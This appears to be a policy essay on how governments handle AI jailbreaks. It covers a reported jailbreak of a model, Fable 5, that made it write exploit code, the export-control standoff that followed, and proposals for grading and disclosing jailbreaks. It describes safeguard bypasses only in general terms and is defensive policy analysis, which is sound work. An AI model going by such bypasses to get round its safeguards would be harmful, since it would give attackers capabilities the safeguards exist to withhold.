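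Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's finding in the margin. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and at least eight models, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way.

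Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in the result. Its first statement had also mentioned the discovery of known, minor flaws but left out the exploit code. But outside specialists broadly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own software. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Mythos stands out because it can search an enormous program for hours and then combine the flaws it finds into a complete attack. He said Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do that.

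Officials maintained that the jailbreak did unlock dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A reasonable argument for this view is that an attacker who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, rather than the weak model they would get by doing the same elsewhere. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might therefore deserve more attention than a large one in a weaker model's, because further work might widen it.

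This is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't show that the gap could be widened. None of the officials whom Axios and Fortune quoted described evidence that it could. CAISI later tested the safeguards in place in June and the improved ones and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account of the severity, though that account rests on a report that few outsiders have read.

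### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that one reason was officials' insistence on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They argued that the order had taken a useful tool away from defenders while other models, including some Chinese ones, could do similar work.

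On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

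In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before, and MeriTalk notes that some routine coding and debugging work would go to the older model while Anthropic refined the filter. The government had accepted a mitigation for one technique, but Fable 5 remained open to undiscovered jailbreaks.

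Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials when it identified significant jailbreaks, let them test its responses, and take part in the new clearinghouse. Under the executive order, the clearinghouse deals with software bugs, so reports of jailbreaks would presumably go to CAISI or another agency. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

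Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Executive Order 14409 says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize any mandatory licensing of new models, but the approval is legally compatible with it because the Commerce Department relied on its separate powers over exports. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that those powers were never designed for a publicly available model that people use over the internet, and that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

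### How the charter would have handled it

The VEP would not have covered Amazon's jailbreak. Amazon had told Anthropic before Jassy spoke to the White House, so the flaw already counted as publicly known and the board had no disclosure decision to make. No official is reported to have wanted to keep the jailbreak secret. The government wanted to make Anthropic act, which the VEP cannot do.

It would also have been slow. Suppose the Treasury had submitted the jailbreak and recommended disclosure on the day Jassy reported it, and no other agency had objected. Allowing for the federal holiday on 19 June, the charter's time limits would have run as follows.

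| Step in the charter | Latest date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 12 June | Anthropic had withdrawn both models |
| The agencies respond | 22 June | Talks had stalled and resumed |
| The government informs the vendor | 1 July | Fable 5 was back in use |

These are maximum times, so officials could have moved faster, especially under the one-day emergency rule if they believed a China-linked group was using the jailbreak. Resolving a disagreement between agencies would have taken longer.

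Even so, some of the charter's steps would have improved on what happened. Officials seem to have acted on phone calls and a company's report, and their letter to Anthropic didn't identify the flaw. A VEP submission would have included a written description of it. The charter also requires a list of affected products, so somebody would have had to ask which other models would do the same thing. Anthropic published its own first answer to that question within hours of the order. If CAISI had answered it beforehand, the government would have known that the behavior was common, and Anthropic could not have dismissed an unfavorable result as a misunderstanding.

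A shared assessment would have helped for a similar reason. The Treasury, Commerce and Defense Departments were already involved and all have seats on the board, so the process would have given them several days to compare evidence before anyone issued an order. Several of the defense questions in Annex B also apply to jailbreaks, but the annex has no question that plainly covers how much an attacker would gain compared with the tools already available, which became the central issue in the dispute over Fable 5.

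The charter also provides a way to notify the vendor. Anthropic already had the technical details from Amazon, so a notice would have added little about the jailbreak. A written account of the government's concern would have been more useful. Stamos compared the situation to aviation, where Boeing knows why regulators have grounded an aircraft and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. The VEP gives vendors no such guidance, because it sets no standard for an adequate repair. Anthropic also could not have presented its tests of other models to the board, since vendors have no seat on it. CNAS concluded that the government needs a standing process for jailbreaks.

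If Amazon had told the Treasury but not Anthropic about the jailbreak, the vendor would not have known about it, and on the broad reading of the charter the Treasury would have had to submit it to the VEP. The exclusion for misusing available features probably wouldn't have applied, because the technique got past a limit that Anthropic had deliberately set, even if only as a precaution. But few agencies would have had much reason to argue for secrecy, because those with access to Mythos 5 didn't need a jailbreak.

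## Proposals to extend review to AI flaws

After the Fable 5 dispute, several groups proposed better ways to handle jailbreaks. Most of their proposals concern flaws that researchers or companies report, and barely cover flaws that an agency finds itself and wants to keep secret, which are the kind the VEP exists to review. To bring such flaws under review, the government could read the current charter as covering them, amend the charter, or set up a separate process. It could also require agencies to disclose every AI flaw they find.

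### Reading the current charter to include AI

The quickest option would leave the charter's text unchanged. The White House would tell agencies in writing that a weakness in a model, its training data or its safeguards can count as a vulnerability, and that they must submit any such weakness that meets the charter's other conditions.

A year before the release of ChatGPT, Stanford researchers Dempsey and Grotto argued for a similar default. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, they call for federal cybersecurity policies to address the weaknesses of AI systems explicitly. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) reasons that AI models are software, so these policies should already apply to them, and governments shouldn't treat AI risks separately unless someone shows that they differ from other digital risks. But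 Dempsey also warns that if a policy doesn't mention AI, many people may not realize that it covers AI. Dempsey and Grotto therefore recommend assuming that existing policies include AI and, at least in the short run, amending or interpreting them to say so.

Neither Dempsey's article nor the paper's abstract mentions the VEP. One of Dempsey's examples is a CISA directive that requires federal agencies to accept reports of flaws from outside researchers, and the article is mainly about getting such reports to organizations that can fix the flaws. Applying the same default to the VEP is a reasonable extension of the argument. But the default serves as a reminder to agencies that forget, and it may not persuade an agency that wants a flaw left unfixed in order to exploit it.

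For many AI flaws, a reminder that the charter already covers them would be enough. Its definition fits bugs in serving software and injection flaws that leak data, and a short memo could add that a jailbreak defeats one of the internal controls the charter mentions. The White House could issue the memo in a week, without legislation or a new office.

A memo can't fix rules that give bad results however officials read them, because changing those rules requires an amendment. With only a memo, a backdoor that a vendor planted would still count as publicly known, and a jailbreak that testers found under a non-disclosure agreement could still escape review. Each agency would also still decide in private whether its own flaw qualifies. The memo could reduce this problem by requiring agencies to record their reasons whenever they decide that an AI flaw doesn't qualify, and to share those records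 with the board's other members.

### Amending the charter

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal to amend the charter for AI flaws, but earlier work contains parts of one. Dempsey and Grotto favor explicit references to AI in cybersecurity policy generally. Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosure to focus more on users, and Polley wanted Annex B to take more account of consumers and industry.

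A new definition of a vulnerability could add misuse, the fourth category in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, to the charter's three kinds of harm to information. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice would then clearly count as a vulnerability. Other amendments could prevent a flaw from being treated as public just because the vendor that planted it knows about it, and could limit the exemption for non-disclosure agreements to flaws the developer already knows about.

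The board would need someone who can judge such cases. The Commerce Department has a seat, so it could bring specialists from CAISI as advisers without any change in membership. They could reproduce a jailbreak, check whether it works on other companies' models and estimate how long a foreign team would need to find it.

Warning users would matter most when a vendor can't or won't act. Suppose an agency finds that a popular email assistant leaks its owner's contacts, and the small company that makes it doesn't respond. The current charter lets the board warn selected organizations. An amended charter could require the board to warn users or record why it chose not to. Users who were warned could disconnect the assistant from their mailboxes even without a patch.

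The best reason to choose an amendment over a memo is that explicit rules are harder to evade. Under an amendment, an agency could no longer keep a jailbreak from the board by deciding that it isn't a vulnerability.

But any definition will become outdated. One written in 2026 with jailbreaks in mind may miss flaws in the AI agents of 2028, and one broad enough to cover every flaw might require an agency to submit every odd chatbot response. Officials could keep the definition general and list examples in an annex that the board revises each year.

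The charter is executive policy that the next president can rewrite, which is a harder problem to fix. Congress could at least make backsliding visible by requiring the yearly public appendix to count AI flaws separately. Even a count of zero would be informative, because it would mean that agencies either find no such flaws or don't submit them.

### A separate process for jailbreaks

CNAS recommends a standing process for jailbreaks, run by CAISI and the NSA. The two agencies would accept new reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other developers' models, assess its severity, share the results within the government and authorize publication when that is safe. They would also meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The VEP has no regular estimate of how soon someone else is likely to find a similar jailbreak, and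 these meetings would give officials one.

Under the CNAS proposal, the government's response would depend on how serious the jailbreak was. For a minor one, the developer might only have to block the attack. For a serious one, it might have to repair the safeguards more broadly, check users' identities or end public access to the model. Officials could also protect the likely victims, for example by helping water companies secure their networks. CNAS doesn't say what legal power the government would use if a developer refused to cooperate.

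Under the CNAS proposal, officials would judge severity on four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests for which the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields.
- Depth is the length of the task it survives, from a single exchange to a long job carried out by an agent.
- Unlocks is the danger of what the model then provides, compared with what people can already get.
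- Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early version of a scale it had worked on with other companies, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. It also has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. Graders add the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

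Suppose NSA analysts spend three months developing a jailbreak for a leading hosted model. The jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on programs that no other public model can attack, which saves even an expert weeks of work. It helps with most kinds of hacking but not with biology. It keeps working for several exchanges but fails on long agent tasks. Only someone very skilled with language models can use it, and it usually takes many attempts.

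| What the graders consider | CNAS axes | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help provided | Unlocks: high | Capability gain: 4, the maximum |
| Range of requests | Universality: medium | Breadth: high |
| Length of task | Depth: medium | No separate score |
| Effort needed to use it | No separate score | Ease of weaponization: low |
| How easily others could get it | Diffusion: lowest | Discoverability: 0 |

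The two scales mostly agree, but only the companies' scale combines its scores into a total. With CNAS's axes, officials would have to decide how much a high danger matters when only one team has the jailbreak. On the companies' scale, the two low scores would reduce the total. Graders can then raise the level if the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

One reason to raise a flaw's level on the scale is that it is unlikely to be repaired soon. Britain's equities process treats a similar fact as a reason for exclusion, since it does not cover software that is vulnerable by design. The difference makes sense if the scale is meant to show how urgently to respond, while the British rule is meant to determine whether reporting a flaw to the vendor would help. A government that used the scale for equities decisions would need to keep these purposes separate.

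Discoverability creates a more serious problem for an equities process. A jailbreak scores 0 on this measure if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If the NSA counted itself as a trusted reporter, keeping a jailbreak secret would lower the jailbreak's rated severity, which would then seem to justify the secrecy. Diffusion has a similar weakness because it partly measures who has the jailbreak now. An equities board would need to disregard its own secrecy and estimate only how hard the jailbreak would be for others to find.

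Grades also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and therefore be graded informational overall. The board's yearly review of restricted flaws would be much too slow to keep grades current, because a jailbreak could lose most of its value to attackers, and to the NSA, as soon as another company released a comparable model without safeguards.

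The companies also have a stake in the grades. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's own scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that people will doubt the credibility of a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and suggests that an independent standards group run it. One candidate is OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. It is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, including poisoned data, with founding members from NIST, CISA and the NSA.

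In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another system for rating AI jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it rates them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Industry may be converging on the same few factors, but the Forum's scale would still leave companies grading themselves.

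Resilient Cyber also points out that the four scores leave out where people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Conventional scores have this fault too, and CISA has replaced them as the basis for deciding which flaws federal agencies must patch first. Annex B handles this better than either jailbreak scale because its considerations for officials include how people use the product and how much harm an attack could do.

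The case for a separate process is that CAISI's staff have the skill to test a jailbreak on a dozen models in the time the VEP gives agencies to reply to a notice. A temporary team would soon have to reassemble, because there will always be more flaws to review. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt.

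However, the CNAS proposal covers only jailbreaks that someone reports to the government. It doesn't require the NSA to submit jailbreaks it discovers itself or forbid agencies to use a reported jailbreak before the developer blocks it. It would also make the NSA a joint host, although the NSA has an interest in keeping some flaws secret. A rule that every jailbreak entering the process must reach the developer within a few days would remove most of this concern.

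Dempsey's warning against separating AI from the rest of cybersecurity also applies here. An attack on a coding agent may combine a prompt injection with an ordinary bug in the agent's tools. If the injection goes to one process and the bug to another, neither reviewing group sees the whole attack, and an agency could choose whichever process is more likely to let it keep the flaw secret. The two processes could share a submission form and refer cases to each other. That would solve the problem for mixed attacks, but the charter would still have to say which body decides when they disagree.

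### Disclosure without the option of secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that no AI company controls. Researchers would prove their identity and could submit jailbreaks year-round. The clearinghouse would grade each one on a common scale, with outside specialists checking the dangerous material. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish and collect a company-funded reward. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks people find in each model and how long developers take to fix them.

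Until such a body exists, they want developers to make some of these changes themselves. Non-disclosure agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is out or a set period has passed. Developers should publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, and researchers should be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert. Published statistics would show if the company's leaders overruled the expert.

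The model for the clearinghouse is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. Developers that currently exclude jailbreaks from their programs most need an outside channel, but they may be the slowest to join.

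*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure must become a joint national and international effort by governments, vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. The article concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but the same institutions would have to pass on many warnings about flaws in AI.

None of these proposals would require an intelligence agency to disclose a flaw it wanted to keep secret. The clearinghouse would receive reports from researchers and users, and FLARE-AI passes on whatever its users choose to send. Agencies could still keep flaws secret unless Congress or the president ordered them to report every AI flaw they find to the developer or a clearinghouse within a fixed time. Nobody appears to have proposed such an order in print for AI flaws.

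A fixed rule of disclosure suits jailbreaks of American hosted models, because disclosure was the better choice in the toy model even when the fix was poor. Agencies would not have to argue over a question that nearly always has the same answer, and developers would know what to expect from government testers.

The rule works badly for other AI flaws. It would require the Pentagon to tell a foreign army's contractor how to fool that army's drones, and the NSA to alert a Chinese developer to a backdoor that the developer may have planted. Lawmakers could limit the rule to products that Americans widely use, and let agencies warn the companies that host a suspect model instead of its developer. But agencies would disagree about whether hard cases fall within those limits, so they would still need a small equities process to decide them.

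Telling governments about reported jailbreaks also carries a risk, because an agency that received one from the clearinghouse could use it during the embargo against a developer that hadn't yet blocked it. The risk is small if the developer acts within days, but larger if it takes months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave leave the length of the embargo open. Anthropic now allows 30 days for serious software flaws, and developers can usually change a filter faster than a maintainer can rewrite a program. The clearinghouse could also tell governments only how serious the jailbreak is at first, and withhold the technical details until the developer has a fix.

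### Rules in Britain, China and the European Union

In non-binding advice in September 2025, Britain's NCSC and UK AISI encouraged developers to accept public reports of safeguard bypasses, the British term for jailbreaks and similar attacks. They recommended that a developer first fix the weaknesses its own staff can find, then define clearly which bypasses it wants to hear about and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a reporting program can't make up for poor basic security.

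This advice is for outside researchers and doesn't cover a bypass that GCHQ discovers and wants to use. But it is consistent with Britain's promise to disclose anything people report to the NCSC. That promise gives researchers more certainty than any published US rule.

Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also restrict the publication of details before a fix exists and forbid anyone to give unpublished flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's vendor. Microsoft warned in 2022 that the regulations might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for attacks.

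The ministry has shown that it takes reporting seriously. Log4Shell, Anthropic's example, came to light when an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

The Chinese regulations cover hardware and software and don't mention AI. They clearly apply to a bug in a Chinese company's model-serving software. They might also apply to a jailbreak or backdoor, since a model is arguably software, but the ministry hasn't clearly said so. If the NSA told a Chinese developer about a bug in one of the developer's programs, the developer would have to inform the Chinese government within two days. An American agency should assume that a warning about a backdoor would also be reported.

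From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using. A manufacturer must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

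The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and it doesn't require harm to information. That definition could include a jailbreak, but it is less clear whether a model is a product under the act. The act covers software and hardware sold in the EU and the remote services a product needs to work, so an assistant on a phone and the servers behind it probably count. A model that people reach only through a website probably doesn't. The act defines software as computer code, which model weights aren't, but a model built into a product should count as part of that product. Free open-weight models that nobody supplies commercially are exempt.

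The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A jailbreak that has caused no harm isn't a serious incident, so the duty usually wouldn't cover a secret jailbreak until somebody used it.

While the Cyber Resilience Act was under negotiation in 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that governments could use the act's early vulnerability reports for spying. They asked lawmakers to forbid this or drop the reports. An American clearinghouse that notifies government bodies would raise the same concern.

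The European and Chinese rules govern what companies must tell governments about flaws. Neither makes an intelligence agency tell companies about a flaw it found by itself, which is the kind of disclosure the VEP governs. A US law that copied either rule would bring American agencies more reports of AI flaws without limiting what those agencies could do with them.

### Arguments against any extension

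One objection to every option that adds AI flaws to government review is that the VEP already has enough to do. Daniel and Healey have called for "moving beyond" it because of the flaws AI finds in ordinary software. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the 2025 total. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly release. A wave of outages in November, which affected the NSA among others, suggests that the rush to install patches is also causing failures.

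If US agencies had found 1 percent of those 100,000 flaws first, they would have had about 1,000 to submit, or about 83 for each monthly meeting. Most would never reach the board, because agencies settle uncontested cases beforehand. But even a tenth of the 83 would make for a long meeting when some concern weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove.

Disclosed flaws then enter a public system that has its own problems. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. A jailbreak reported to this system would compete for attention with thousands of software bugs that have known fixes.

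These figures are a good argument for streamlining the process but a weaker one for leaving AI out. The great majority of the new flaws are in ordinary software, which the VEP covers whether or not it is extended to AI. Bugs in AI infrastructure are already part of that workload. Backdoors are unlikely to add much to it, because agencies will rarely discover one.

Jailbreaks could greatly increase the number of cases to review. An automated search might produce several hundred universal jailbreaks of one model in a week, and under a literal reading of the rules, the agency would have to submit each one. If all the jailbreaks that a single fix would block counted as one case, several hundred cases could shrink to a handful. The agencies could also set a minimum severity. A minimum based on the companies' scale would exclude any flaw that gives attackers no new capability.

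Another filter could be how much a new jailbreak lowers the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organization FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models, tested under identical conditions, for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. If one model costs $200 to jailbreak and another costs $100,000, a new $150 jailbreak of the first changes little, and the agency could send it straight to the developer. A $150 jailbreak of the second would be serious because it would save an attacker almost $100,000.

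The agencies could save still more time by reviewing only the jailbreaks that one of them wants to keep secret and sending the rest straight to the developer. The workload would then depend on how often agencies ask for secrecy rather than on how many jailbreaks exist, and an agency could avoid the paperwork by disclosing. However, an agency might hold on to a jailbreak without either disclosing it or asking to keep it secret. Automatic disclosure after a deadline would help, provided that somebody could audit the agencies' files.

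Another worry is that review would legitimize hoarding. An American agency that keeps a jailbreak secret currently does so without any official approval specific to AI. If the board approved the secrecy, the agency could describe it as a carefully considered decision by ten departments. Other agencies might then start collecting AI flaws because a procedure for keeping them exists. Foreign governments could cite the American process to defend their own collections.

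This could happen, but without review, a single agency would decide privately whether to disclose a flaw. Review also forces agencies to reconsider flaws they have withheld, as they did with the ten older flaws they disclosed in fiscal year 2023. An extension that reported no separate figures for AI flaws would be easier to criticize as a cover for hoarding.

The strongest practical objection is that developers might stop sharing with government testers. Developers grant this access largely voluntarily, including the wider early access that Anthropic has promised "designated government partners" (Quartz, 2026). If a company thought testers might pass a jailbreak to intelligence officers who could keep it secret, its lawyers would have good reason to limit what testers see. The government would then find fewer flaws, and the public would be less safe than without the extension.

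Giving CAISI a seat on the board would make this problem worse, as would the CNAS plan for CAISI and the NSA to run a process together. CAISI's specialists would hear why an agency wants to keep a jailbreak secret while also asking the developer of the affected model for access to its next one. The developer couldn't easily tell which role they were playing.

Britain's rule for reported flaws suggests a remedy. The US government could promise that any flaw its testers find through a developer's cooperation, or that a researcher reports to CAISI, will go to the developer and will never be considered for secrecy. Only flaws that an agency found without the developer's help could go to the board. The promise would need to be in the testing agreements as well as the charter, because a company can enforce a contract but not an executive policy. CAISI could still advise the board, as long as the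 staff who do so don't test the same company's models. That separation may be hard to maintain in an office as small as CAISI.
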